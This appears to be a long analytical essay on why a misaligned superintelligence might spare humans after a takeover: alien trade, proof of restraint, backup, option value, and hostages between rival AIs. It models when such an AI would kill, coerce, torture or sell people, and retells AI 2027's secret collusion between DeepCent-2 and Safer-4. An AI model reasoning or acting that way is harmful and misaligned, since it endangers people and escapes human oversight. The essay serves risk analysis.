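Yudkowsky and Soares, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describe the most plausible way they know for humanity to go on living after a superintelligence arrives. The AI keeps records of the people who once lived and sends out probes to harvest the stars. Far away, the probes meet aliens defended by their own superintelligence. The aliens buy a copy of the records and use it to run digital humans for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares call this an alien zoo and don't consider it a happy ending.

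In this scenario, the AI never needs to keep people alive. A record of humans takes almost no resources to store, and the AI can send a copy on every probe and sell it again to the next aliens it meets. Some buyers might insist on real humans, as a collector insists on the original painting. The AI could grow some from stored DNA, and the buyers would have trouble telling them from the originals.

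Aliens who cared about people might instead pay the AI for having kept them alive. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists this as one of several reasons a misaligned AI might spare people. It estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources it eventually reaches by well under a billionth. Keeping people only as digital copies might reduce those resources by a trillionth. Partly for this reason, it puts the chance of human extinction after an AI takeover at only about 25 percent, though it expects about half of all people to die. Those figures also allow for AIs that themselves care slightly about people, so they are weak evidence of how much the prospect of payment from aliens would protect people.

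A reader objected that a billionth of everything could still be a whole galaxy, which would be very useful to the AI. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, where he compares asking an AI to leave Earth its sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170 billion. Arnault would say no, but he would presumably agree if he got something worth $100 in return, so whether the AI would keep humans depends on how much the aliens would offer.

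Aliens who wanted the AI to keep people alive would also have to pay more for living people than for records of them. If they paid 10 units for each living person and the same for each brain scan from which they could revive someone, the AI would do better to scan everyone, kill them and save the upkeep. To discourage this, the aliens would have to pay less for scans of people the AI had killed. But once those people were dead, kind aliens would want to buy the scans anyway, so an AI that expected this would have little to lose by killing them.

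Alien buyers might not be kind, and an AI that sold humans to the highest bidder would have no reason to ask what the bidder planned to do with them.

### Good treatment as proof of restraint

The fullest argument for keeping people as proof of restraint is in an online essay about a misaligned AI that doesn't know whether alien civilizations exist, where they are or how they reason. It might someday meet an AI that still serves its own makers and would punish or shun an AI that had killed its makers. Sparing people would reduce this risk and use few resources. The essay advises against relying on this argument and concedes that it is weakest for an AI that considers only what its actions cause, because such an AI would stop protecting people as soon as it saw nothing more to gain.

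Another writer proposes using radio to strengthen this incentive. People would warn possible aliens that Earth may soon produce a dangerous AI, and that nobody should run any code or build any machine described in a later message from Earth. They would also propose that aliens treat an AI better if it has treated its makers well, and say that people would do the same for any AI the aliens built.

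The writer suggests aiming at sunlike stars in the Andromeda galaxy, using existing transmitters such as those of NASA's Deep Space Network. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light-years away, so the AI would have to wait some 5 million years before it could learn anything from the lack of an answer. Critics replied that the signal would need far too much energy to be heard that far away. A supporter answered that it didn't need to be heard, because someone alone with a murderer might shout out of an open window without knowing whether any police were outside, just to make the murderer hesitate.

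The murderer hesitates because police are often outside. A superintelligence could work out how far the signal would carry and how likely anyone was to receive it. By Hanson and colleagues' estimates, the chance of finding an expanding civilization in a particular galaxy is very small. The promise is also weak in the case it is meant for, because if a misaligned AI takes control of Earth, people will no longer be able to decide how anyone treats an alien AI.

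#### What the proof would cost

For good treatment to prove anything, an AI that couldn't be trusted must find it too expensive to copy. Let *W* be what an AI gains from being trusted. Aliens learn something from its treatment of people only if

cost to a trustworthy AI < *W* < cost to an untrustworthy AI

If keeping people takes a billionth of an AI's resources, and being trusted is worth more than that, a trustworthy AI and an untrustworthy one will both keep them, so doing so won't show which is which. The essay acknowledges part of this problem when it compares such restraint to a rich donor giving away a tiny fraction of a fortune for reputation. It suggests that more generous treatment would be more convincing. But doubling the resources required of both AIs helps only if the untrustworthy one gives up first.

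An impatient AI might be the first to give up on sparing people, because it would lose more from a month's delay. Sparing people could therefore show aliens that an AI plans for the long term. That would be useful for them to know, but a patient AI could also be planning to betray the aliens later.

Aliens might not care how an AI treats its makers. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* (If Anyone Builds It) that nobody calls a man a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his barn. AIs could likewise respect each other's property while ignoring that of humans. The comparison applies best to aliens about as powerful as the AI. Much weaker aliens would have good reason to ask how it had treated humans, who were also weaker than it, although they would also have less to offer it.

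#### What the aliens could see

If the AI expanded at half the speed of light and met aliens after 488 million years, they would be 244 million light-years from Earth, ignoring the expansion of the universe. Even with a telescope that could pick out individual people, the aliens would see them as they had been 244 million years earlier. An inspector travelling to Earth at half the speed of light would take another 488 million years.

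The AI could solve this by keeping people near its frontier, but it could also wait until it detects aliens. Suppose two civilizations start a billion light-years apart and expand toward each other at half the speed of light. They meet after a billion years, and the AI's leading probes see the first light from the aliens' expansion after about 670 million. The AI then has about 330 million years to grow a human population from stored DNA and treat it very well. An AI that expected to meet hidden civilizations couldn't count on so much warning, so it would have more reason to keep some people ready.

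The essay concedes that forgery is one of the weakest points in its argument. A friend of the author imagined people with altered brains who were made to smile for the cameras. If an AI could kill everyone and fake the evidence with fewer resources than it would need to look after them, other AIs would expect this and ignore the evidence, so there would be no reason to look after anybody. The essay's only answer is that an honest AI would welcome visitors and leave durable records.

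#### Inspecting minds instead

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to have better ways of establishing trust that don't require humans. The AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others could see they were honest, or jointly build a third AI that both sides trusted.

The essay's reply is that an AI would be reluctant to open its mind to a stranger, because doing so might reveal its weaknesses as well as its goals. A more advanced stranger might also present a convincing false mind. Humans are separate from the AI, so it can show them to the stranger without exposing its own mind.

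Exposing its own mind would be dangerous for a superintelligence, but an alien AI that could fake a mind could probably also fake a contented human population. The two sides could also build the third AI without giving each other full access to their own minds. Humans would be most useful as evidence if inspecting minds was too dangerous and faking a healthy society was too difficult. Both conditions could hold, but they seem unlikely to last through hundreds of millions of years of technical progress.

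### Ten percent of ten percent

One participant in an online discussion gave rough figures for the whole argument. An early AI might see a 10 percent chance of meeting aliens, and a 10 percent chance that having spared people would then make the difference to its survival. The benefit is

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

or a 1 percent better chance of survival. If everything the AI will ever have depends on its survival, this is ten million times the cost of giving up a billionth of its resources. The figures are guesses, and they could be too low for an AI that believed the grabby aliens model, since an AI that went on expanding would then almost certainly meet somebody.

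But the calculation compares sparing people with leaving no trace of them. An AI could keep records instead, including DNA and brain scans, or frozen brains if it couldn't yet scan them. Let *p* be the chance of meeting aliens, *q* the chance that living people would then save the AI, and *r* the chance that records would do so just as well. The benefit of keeping people alive is only

*B* = *p*(*q* − *r*)

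With *p* and *q* both at 10 percent, this gives:

| Chance that records would do as well (*r*) | Benefit of living people (*B*) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 100 |
| 9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 9.99% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | none |

For predicting aliens' behavior or trading with them, *r* is probably close to *q*. It could be close to zero for proving restraint, because a record of the people an AI has killed proves that it didn't show restraint. But if the AI could pass off newly grown people as survivors, *r* would be close to *q* for that purpose too.

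Even a benefit of 1 in 100,000 is far larger than an upkeep of a billionth, so upkeep alone wouldn't decide the matter. The risk from people (*R*) is more likely to decide it. If leaving them alive raised the chance of losing control in the early years by 1 in 1,000, this would cancel the benefit in the second row and far exceed the one in the third. People could also do harm at the meeting by siding with the aliens, and a 10 percent chance of that would cancel even the benefit in the top row.

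The long wait matters too. Suppose the AI values each year's gains one part in a hundred million less than the previous year's. Over 488 million years, a gain shrinks to

*e*^(−4.88) ≈ 0.008

of its original value. The 1 percent benefit is then worth less than 1 part in 10,000. If the AI discounts by one part in a million a year, the gain shrinks by a factor of about 10²¹², and nothing is left that could justify feeding anyone. So the argument works only for an AI that cares almost as much about the distant future as about today.

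The participant who gave the two 10 percent figures thought killing people would be most useful to an AI during its takeover and while it was taking the Earth apart for materials. Once it had surrounded the sun with solar collectors, it would give up almost nothing by sparing people, but an AI that understood the value of sparing them only at that stage might already have killed everyone.

An AI would have reason to keep far more people if it wanted to prove its restraint to aliens than if it wanted to study people or sell them. One good record of humans would be enough for trade, and a small sample could be enough for studying evolution. But if the AI had killed all but 10,000 people, the survivors would hardly prove its restraint to aliens who could find out how many people there had once been.

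A superintelligence that kept humans for this reason might still not leave them the Earth. The same participant suggested a space station with an apartment for everyone, built from about 1,000 cubic kilometers of material. That is about 125 cubic meters per person and a billionth of the Earth's volume. The essay accepts that people kept as proof might have no political power and barely enough to live on. They would get more only if the aliens could tell the difference and cared about it.

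## Humans as a reserve against machine failure

An AI might also keep people in case it failed. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, wrote about this idea before it came up in the 2012 discussion. He ended his notes for a talk at an AI conference with the thought that "existential disasters can happen to anybeing, and Humans are the all-purpose backup" (Vinge, 2010). According to the reader who had interviewed him, Vinge reasoned that if every machine disappeared, people would build superhuman intelligence again, because doing so is in their nature.

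The same notes compare life to a computer program made of many small routines that call one another, which makes it hard to remove one without breaking others. Vinge thought machines might always depend on living things, much as an AI without good robots depends on people for repairs. But his backup argument was about machines that no longer had this dependence, so it applies even to a self-sufficient AI.

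The computer scientist Bill Joy warned in 2000 that the future might not need people. Vinge replied that it might need "us (or something very like us)". The words in brackets considerably weaken the case for keeping humans, because an AI could engineer something like a human but hardier and more obedient.

### A failure that stops machines and spares people

A backup is useful only if it survives whatever destroys the original, which might be an electromagnetic pulse. According to the blog post *Vernor Vinge on semiconductors as a "single point of failure"* (2006), Vinge worried that society relied on a single kind of chip technology, which such a pulse could disable. This is riskier than relying on nails, because no pulse could disable every nail at once. The post raises this comparison as a question, since nails and light bulbs are just as uniform as chips.

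A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere can produce such a pulse without directly injuring anyone on the ground. But a superintelligence could prepare for this by keeping spare computers in metal boxes deep underground, which would take up far less land than a human population.

A flaw shared by every copy of the AI would be harder to guard against. If all the copies run the same software, one bug or piece of hostile code might stop them all, however far apart they are. This is probably the best case for keeping humans as a backup, since human brains don't run that software and the AI can't test for a flaw it hasn't thought of.

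Most other disasters would be worse for people than for machines. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that many models predict an asteroid impact large enough to threaten civilization at most once every 500,000 years, though some models allow for one every 100,000. A computer buried on the Moon could survive such an impact, while people on Earth might starve after a few failed harvests.

The AI could also spread itself across several sites. If it had six independent sites, each with a 10 percent chance of failing in a given century, the chance of losing all six in that century would be one in a million. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, called self-sufficient settlements away from Earth humanity's best hope of long-term survival, but complained that it cost $5,000 to $10,000 to put a kilogram into orbit. An AI would find such settlements easier to set up, because computers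 don't need air or food.

### Who could rebuild, and what they would build

In the same talk, Vinge imagined civilization falling and recovering repeatedly. He admitted that almost nothing was known about such cycles and asked whether a full recovery was possible. Elsewhere he was more hopeful about raw materials, because the ruins of cities would be richer in most metals than natural ores. Fossil fuels would be harder to replace. One participant in an online discussion argued that humans had already started everything up once, and that other backup systems would be less well tested. That is true, but humans have done it only once, and it took our species about 300,000 years.

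Survivors would also have to live without machines. People in a space station whose life support the AI controlled would die soon after the AI failed. A useful backup population would need its own farms, tools and schools, and enough knowledge to reinvent computers. But people with those abilities could also build a rival while the AI was still running, which would make them a threat to it. The AI might compromise by forbidding computers and leaving sealed libraries for survivors to open after it failed.

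Even a successful recovery might be worthless to the AI if people rebuilt it with a different goal. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarizes Omohundro's argument that an efficient goal-directed system would try to protect its goal from change. Its example is a chess program that has reason to avoid being switched off during a game. If someone switched that program off and people later wrote one that plays checkers, the new program would not serve the old one's goal.

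The value of the backup is a product of four numbers:

*B* = *f* × *s* × *r* × *g*

Here *f* is the chance that every machine fails, *s* is the chance that people survive the same event, *r* is the chance that the survivors build another superintelligence, and *g* is how much of the old AI's goal the new one would achieve, as a fraction of what the old one would have achieved. Suppose *f* is 1 percent and *s* and *r* are both 50 percent. The chance that people will produce a successor is then 1 in 400. If only one in a million possible successors would share the AI's goal, and the rest would do nothing for it, *B* is 1 in 400 million, or 2.5 billionths. This is more than an upkeep of one billionth of the AI's resources, but a 1 in 400 million chance that people would bring the AI down would cancel *B*.

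The true value of *g* could even be negative. A successor that wanted screws might melt down all the paperclips its predecessor had made.

The AI could raise *g* by leaving copies of itself in vaults for survivors to restart. But people who had lived under it might prefer to smash the copies. To prevent this, it could bring people up to revere the vaults, or hide what was in them. A sealed computer that switched itself on when it stopped receiving a signal would be simpler and wouldn't need anyone's cooperation.

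Vinge wrote about what "post-Singularity life" in general should welcome, and he seems not to have had in mind an AI with a goal of its own to protect. He told Marshall, in *time will tell*, that he didn't expect the first superhuman minds to wipe out the rest, because living costs would be low and cooperation very profitable. If an AI only wanted the universe to contain intelligent minds, almost any successor would satisfy it, and *g* would be close to 1. *B* would then be about 1 in 400, and people would be a valuable reserve.

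### Waiting before an irreversible act

The broader argument, from option value, applies even if the machines never fail. Extinction can't be undone, so an AI that isn't sure whether it will ever want people should wait before killing them.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyzes such a choice for wilderness, where the benefits of development are uncertain and development is permanent. It shows that someone who expects to learn more should be more cautious about developing a natural area than someone who ignores that prospect, even if neither minds taking risks. Someone who leaves a valley wild this year can still turn it into a reservoir next year, but can't restore the old valley after flooding it.

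The OECD lists three conditions for this kind of option value: the outcome is uncertain, the act is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more before acting. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares the idea with a similar one from business, where a company may do better to wait a year before investing in a factory it couldn't resell.

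Suppose an AI has two periods to consider. It can kill everyone now, or keep them for one period and then decide. By the second period it will know whether people are useful. Let *p* be the chance that they are, and *V* what they would then be worth after paying for their later upkeep. Waiting pays if

*pV* > *U* + *R*

where *U* and *R* are the upkeep and risk during the first period. If *p* is 20 percent, *V* is 100, *U* is 4 and *R* is 1, the AI spends 5 to gain 20 on average, so it waits.

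Learning makes all the difference here. Suppose that keeping useless people through the second period would lose the AI 30, because it would have found better uses for the land. If it were never going to find out whether people were useful, keeping them in that period would be worth

0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 30 = −4

on average. It would have no reason to keep them in the second period, and so no reason to spend 5 on keeping them in the first. An AI that expects to learn keeps them for now, but four times out of five it kills them later.

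The comparison with wilderness has a weakness, because people, unlike a valley, could attack the AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that eliminating people would guarantee that they posed no further threat. If people used the waiting period to build a stronger AI, the first AI couldn't undo that either. Suppose everything the first AI hopes to achieve is worth a million in the same units. An *R* of 1 then represents a one-in-a-million chance of losing it all. If the chance were 1 in 50,000, *R* would be 20 and waiting would no longer be worthwhile. So irreversibility favors delay only if the AI is already very safe from people.

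### What a freezer could restore

An AI could keep the option open without keeping everyone alive. Recreating people might take more resources than preserving them, but the AI would have to do it only if it turned out to want them. If that took resources worth *c*, and the recreated people would do just as well, waiting would pay only if

*pc* > *U* + *R*

With the same numbers, *c* would have to be more than 25, which is five times what the AI would spend on keeping people through the first period.

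Stored genomes would take up the least space. A human genome has about three billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, and any two people differ at only about one letter in a thousand. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, includes the idea that AI-led missions could put human DNA and knowledge in space as a time capsule. But somebody would have to turn the computer file into a living cell and the cell into a baby, which nobody can yet do.

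Using frozen embryos would avoid part of this work. Women have given birth to healthy children from embryos frozen about 30 years earlier. Without women to carry the embryos, the AI would need artificial wombs. These have kept premature lambs alive for a few weeks but have never taken a human from embryo to birth.

| What the AI keeps | What it could restore later | What would remain if every machine failed |
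|---|---|---|
| Genomes | babies, if it could build embryos and wombs | data that nobody could read |
| Frozen embryos | babies, if it had wombs | nothing, once the freezers warmed up |
| Brain scans | adults with memories and skills, if it could run the scans or build bodies for them | data that nobody could read |
| Independent colony of 10,000 | a living society, within centuries | the same society, if it survived |

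To turn babies into a working society, the AI would have to raise the first generation itself, using recordings to teach them languages that no living person spoke. The children might manage surprisingly well. In Nicaragua around 1980, deaf children who had no common language created a new one within a few years of attending school together. But the society the AI raised could be very different from the one it had destroyed, and might lack whatever the AI later found it wanted.

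Scans would preserve much more, including friendships and professional skills, and the restored people could start work at once. But scanning is also the furthest from present technology. An AI that killed people before it could scan them might freeze their brains in case it could scan them later.

A colony is the only one of the four that needs no new technology. Growing at 1 percent a year, 10,000 people would take about 1,400 years to reach eight billion. They would remember how to raise children and settle quarrels, but few would know how to make a chip. They could also carry frozen embryos to term, which would restore some of the genetic variety lost with everyone else. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some conclusions about option value change when a developer can choose how much land to develop instead of all or none. An AI could likewise keep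 a few people instead of everyone or no one, and the first 10,000 would preserve most of the option's value.

The colony is also the only option that could serve as Vinge's backup, provided it could feed itself. A running AI could use the freezers and files, but they would be useless if the AI failed and nobody was left to open them.

The best argument against relying on storage is that an AI can't know which details to record for a use it hasn't thought of. Victorian collectors who stuffed birds didn't know scientists would later extract DNA from the skins, DNA that a painting would not have preserved. But the scientists didn't need living birds, and an AI could similarly preserve details it hadn't thought to record by freezing whole bodies. This would still take far fewer resources than feeding living people.

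### When there is less left to learn

The reason to wait weakens as the AI becomes more certain. Suppose it starts with a probability *p* of 20 percent that people have some important use. If there is one, each decade of research has an even chance of finding it. The expected gain from one more decade is then half of *p* times *V*, with *V* still at 100.

| Decades of research without success | Chance that a use exists (*p*) | Expected gain from another decade |
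|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10 |
| 1 | 11% | 5.6 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 3.0% | 1.5 |

If keeping people for another decade comes to 5 in upkeep and risk, the AI waits two decades to find a use for them and then stops keeping them. If it finds a use before then, it keeps them as long as they remain the most efficient way to serve that use.

A superintelligence might do a decade's worth of research in a week. Keeping people alive until it finished would then take only a week's food, but this reason for keeping them would also end after a week. It would have reason to wait much longer only for questions it couldn't answer by thinking, such as whether unknown observers will someday appear or whether its hardware has a fault that takes centuries to show.

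The AI would never be completely certain that it had no use for humans. Once it controlled many star systems, feeding everyone on Earth might take such a tiny share of its resources that even a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a use for them would justify it. By then, though, it could probably grow people from frozen embryos, and *c* would be tiny as well.

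## Humans as hostages between rival AI systems

A superintelligence that had no use for people might still keep them alive because another AI wanted them alive. Suppose two AIs are fighting over the solar system, and only one of them cares about people. The other is misaligned and controls territory where a billion people live. It threatens to kill them unless its rival hands over its factories on the Moon.

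An AI holding human hostages keeps them only for what a rival AI will give up to save them. The hostages don't need to be skilled or interesting, or to produce anything, as they would if the two AIs were competing for human output. If neither AI cares about people, the rival will give up nothing, and the holder has no reason to feed the hostages. So this reason for keeping humans alive applies only if developers have made one powerful AI care about people and failed with another. Early on, an AI could also use hostages to bargain with human governments, as long as those governments still had something it wanted.

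### When the rival would pay

A rival that simply compares outcomes will meet a demand *D* if

*D* < *L* × (*s* − *t*)

The rival AI values the hostages' survival at *L*. They survive with probability *s* if it pays and *t* if it refuses. Suppose *L* is 20 and the holder demands 10.

| Situation | Survive if rival pays (*s*) | Survive if rival refuses (*t*) | Most the rival would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
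| Believable threat and promise | 90% | 30% | 12 |
| Holder is probably bluffing | 90% | 80% | 2 |
| Holder may kill them anyway | 40% | 30% | 2 |
| Even chance that they are already dead | 45% | 15% | 6 |

The rival gives in only in the first row. Human kidnappers are often bluffing, because killing a captive gains them nothing and could bring a murder charge. A misaligned AI would have less reason to bluff, because killing the hostages after a refusal would free the land and energy they use. The rival could therefore easily believe the threat.

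A rival AI might find the promise to spare the hostages harder to believe than the threat to harm them. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance that compliance will prevent the harm. Someone ordered to stop at gunpoint has no reason to obey if he expects to be shot either way. An AI holding hostages would have a similar problem if it could repeat its demand every year, because each concession would keep them safe only until the next demand.

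The rival also needs proof that the hostages are alive. Human kidnappers send a photograph of the captive with that day's newspaper, and families ask a question that only the captive could answer. A superintelligence could fake the photograph, and with a good enough brain scan it might answer the question too. The rival would ignore proof that was easy to fake and stop making concessions, but it could send a robot to check on the hostages.

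Even then, the rival won't give up 10 for the hostages if it can rescue them for 6, or if it can capture something the holder values and offer an exchange.

### Why a holder keeps hostages alive, and when it kills them

Schelling distinguished taking something by force from making someone hand it over by threatening to hurt them. Such a threat works only while the harm can still be withheld in return for a concession, so a hostage has no value in the negotiation once dead.

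In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described the exchange of hostages as an old way for enemies who distrusted each other to make a promise believable. A ruler whose son lived at a neighbor's court had a lot to lose by attacking. Schelling saw nuclear deterrence as a modern version, in which each side's cities are within reach of the other's missiles.

Medieval rulers used hostages to secure treaties. The English captured King John II of France in battle in 1356. Four years later they let him go home to raise a ransom of three million gold crowns, and took dozens of nobles and townsmen, including two of his sons, as security. The English had good reason to keep these hostages safe, because killing them would have removed the security for the unpaid ransom. When one of the sons ran away in 1363, the king returned to London, where he died the next year.

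Other hostages died when their families broke an agreement. In 1212, after Welsh princes rebelled, King John of England hanged 28 Welsh hostages, according to the chronicler Roger of Wendover. Killing them couldn't undo the revolt, but John was also taking hostages from English barons he suspected, and it showed them that he would carry out his threats. An AI system with only one rival and one demand would have no such reputation to protect, but it could still have a reason to kill its hostages, because it would no longer need to spend resources keeping them alive.

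Some hostages survived a broken agreement. In 1152 John Marshal gave his young son William to King Stephen as a pledge during a siege and then broke the truce. According to a verse biography of William, when Stephen threatened to hang the boy, his father replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to make better sons, meaning that he could replace him. William, who grew up to be regent of England, survived because Stephen couldn't bring himself to kill him, a scruple that a misaligned AI would not have.

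An AI holding a large population hostage could also kill some of them without losing much leverage. If it killed a million of its billion hostages to prove that it was serious, it would still have 99.9 percent of them, whereas a kidnapper who kills his only captive has none left.

### A demand of 10 and an upkeep of 1

Suppose the holder demands 10 units and spends 1 on upkeep, and the rival refuses threats with probability *q*. In the inequality *B* > *U* + *R*, the benefit *B* is the expected payment:

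(1 − *q*) × 10

If *q* is 0.95, the expected payment is 0.5. The holder loses 0.5 on average by keeping people, even before counting any risk from them. It breaks even when *q* is 0.9.

The holder could demand more than 20 to make up for such frequent refusals, but the rival would probably refuse a larger demand more often.

The result also depends on what the 0.95 means. If the rival decides afresh each time, the holder should give up at once. But the holder might instead think that there is a 95 percent chance that the rival never pays and a 5 percent chance that it always does. It could then keep people for a year to find out. If the rival never pays, the holder loses 1. If the rival pays, the holder gains 9 a year for as long as the payments last. Over three years, the attempt is worth

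0.05 × 27 − 0.95 × 1 = 0.4

on average, so it is worth making. Nineteen times out of twenty, though, this reason for keeping the hostages would lapse after a year.

#### Refusing every threat

A rival AI might refuse a demand even if it valued the hostages more than what was demanded, because the holder could repeat the demand. If the rival valued the hostages at 20 and gave up 10 each year, it would have lost 30 by the end of the third year, compared with a single loss of 20 if it had refused. A reputation for refusing might also deter the holder from making any demands.

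Some governments refuse to pay ransoms, and hostages have died under this policy. In 2014 the Islamic State group released French, Spanish and Danish hostages, reportedly in return for ransoms, but killed several hostages from the United States and Britain, which have this policy. Researchers disagree about how much it discourages kidnapping, partly because kidnappers may not know a victim's nationality when they seize someone. A superintelligence would know which AI it was dealing with, so a firm policy of refusal should deter it more than it deters human kidnappers.

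A rival's policy of refusing ransom could remove an AI's only reason to keep its human hostages alive. A kidnapper who expects no ransom can leave people alone, but the AI already controls the territory where its hostages live, and it may clear them off the land if it expects no ransom for them.

A threatener may also punish an agent for committing never to give in, in order to discourage others from doing the same, as Baumann warns in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AIs making incompatible commitments, with each binding a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource before seeing what the other has done. In the hostage case, the rival might bind itself never to give in while the holder bound itself to kill everyone if refused, and then the hostages would die and neither AI would get what it wanted.

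A policy of refusing demands doesn't help a rival against human shields, because the holder doesn't have to demand anything. If the holder puts its data centers under crowded cities, the rival will hesitate to bomb them because the bombs would kill people it cares about. The residents' value to the holder is the damage they prevent, and it lasts until the rival can destroy the data centers without hurting the people above.

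### Why threats reward cruelty

An AI that used people as workers or research subjects might treat them badly because good treatment took too many resources. But an AI holding people hostage could gain directly from their suffering, because the rival would make concessions to prevent it.

In the earlier example, the rival valued the hostages' survival at 20 and their deaths at zero. Suppose it considers torturing them far worse than killing them, and values that outcome at −80. The gap between the best and worst outcomes grows from 20 to 100. With the same chances as in the first row of the table, the most the rival would pay rises from 12 to 60:

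0.6 × (20 − (−80)) = 60

The holder's threat becomes five times as valuable, although the hostages are the same people.

If the rival refused, the holder would have to keep feeding people who brought it nothing, which makes this threat less believable than a threat to kill. The holder could solve this problem by handing the people over to a machine that followed fixed instructions and that the rival could inspect. DiGiovanni mentions subagents bound to auditable instructions as one way AIs might make their commitments believable.

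The holder might also harm its hostages before the rival has refused a demand. Schelling observed that a threat meant to make someone act often works by hurting them until they do, while a threat meant to stop someone from acting requires harm only if they go ahead. The king's sons were safe in London while France kept to the treaty, but people held to force the surrender of a factory might suffer from the first day. The holder would have some reason to keep them healthy, since the rival may concede more for healthy hostages, but that would protect them only from injuries that reduced what the rival would concede.

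An AI that takes hostages may not need living people. If its rival also cares about digital minds, the hostage-taker could scan a few people, run a billion copies and threaten those. Living people would then lose their value as hostages, but there could be far more victims, as with simulated research subjects.

### Threatening something harmless

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization that works on conflict between AIs and on ways to prevent extreme suffering, has studied how to make such threats less dangerous. Its main proposal is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent originally cared about. According to the center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

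In Baumann's example, Alice faces death threats, so she makes herself care strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. A blackmailer can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and Alice stays alive.

Ideally, Alice gives in exactly as often as she did before adopting the surrogate goal. The blackmailer then loses nothing from the change and has no reason to punish her for it, as he might if she had sworn never to pay. She may still lose money to him, because the surrogate goal protects her only from the harm he would otherwise do when she refuses to pay.

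A surrogate goal works only if the blackmailer believes that Alice really cares about the sphere. Otherwise he'll go on threatening her life. The sphere also has to be about as easy to threaten as Alice is, and Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually won't know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other. An AI's makers might also accidentally prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni gives the example of a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could approve, the AI could no longer adopt one.

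DiGiovanni describes a related method in which two AIs bargain as they otherwise would, but agree that if the talks fail they will simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting a real one. He thinks advanced AIs will probably use methods like these anyway, but he worries that an early AI, or the people running it, will make a hasty commitment that rules them out.

#### Tests with language models

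In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each pairing an ordinary threat with a threat to burn money that would cost the threatener the same amount. For example, a threat to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the user's business might be paired with a threat to burn the $100. They wanted the model to give in equally often to both kinds of threat.

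Explaining the idea in the prompt worked poorly. Training the model further on suitable examples and using a three-step method both worked much better, and about equally well. In the three-step method, the model first decided whether a scenario contained a threat against the surrogate goal. If it did, the model rewrote it as the corresponding ordinary threat, then responded to that version in a fresh copy of the conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals. This method also had the fewest side effects, such as treating burnt money as a concern when there was no threat.

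These results show that a model can treat two written threats alike when it has only two possible answers. The further training used GPT-3.5, an old model, and no threatener adapted its threats in response. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports early tests of whether models make commitments that rule out such methods, but adds that very limited capacity is slowing progress.

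No published experiment seems to have tested whether one AI can win concessions from another by threatening human hostages. Perhaps the closest is in *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), where AI agents told to coerce other agents sometimes threatened to harm a named person. However, the targeted agents never gave those threats as their reason for agreeing.

#### What the holder would do with its hostages

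A surrogate goal could make things worse for people in the holder's territory. If the rival cared as much about preventing a platinum sphere from being made as about protecting the hostages, the holder could threaten to make the sphere and get the same concessions without having to feed or house anyone. It would then have no reason to keep hostages. The rival would have prevented killings carried out as part of a threat, but it would still have to stop the holder from killing people for their land.

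### Buying people instead of ransoming them

The rival could pay the holder to let people live. This need not break a policy of refusing threats. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a threat as a harmful act that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in. If the holder wants to build on the land where people live, it would clear them away anyway, so paying it not to is closer to an ordinary purchase. If keeping the people alive costs the holder 1 and the rival values their survival at 20, any payment between those amounts leaves both AIs better off.

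In practice, the rival would struggle to tell a sale from a threat, which Baumann considers a difficult problem in general. The holder could pretend to want the land more than it did, or grow new people from frozen embryos to sell them. The rival might then offer to pay only for people already alive on a certain date.

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* includes a deal much like a sale. In this ending, the American AI, Safer-4, appears to serve its makers' interests. In July 2028 the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, secretly contacts it. DeepCent-2 admits that it is misaligned and considers the Chinese population an annoyance, and asks what Safer-4 will offer it to betray them. Because Safer-4's side is stronger, Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 lets Safer-4 do more or less what it likes with Earth, and will accept an American puppet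 state in China for a few extra percent of the resources.

Neither AI trusts the other, so they design a third, Consensus-1, to enforce their deal, along with chips that can run only Consensus-1. A public peace treaty gives both countries a reason to install the chips. Safer-4 tells the White House about the whole deal, while the Chinese government hears only about the treaty. In 2030 the AIs help bring down the Chinese government in a bloodless coup.

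DeepCent-2 never threatens to kill anyone to get better terms. It gives up people it has no use for, and they survive because Safer-4 wants them to. It also has no reason to hurt them, since their suffering wouldn't win it a larger share of space. The deal could cover everyone on Earth, because Safer-4 wants more than a sample of humanity and DeepCent-2 doesn't have to support them afterward. DeepCent-2 might have won much better terms if it had exploited Safer-4's concern for human life.

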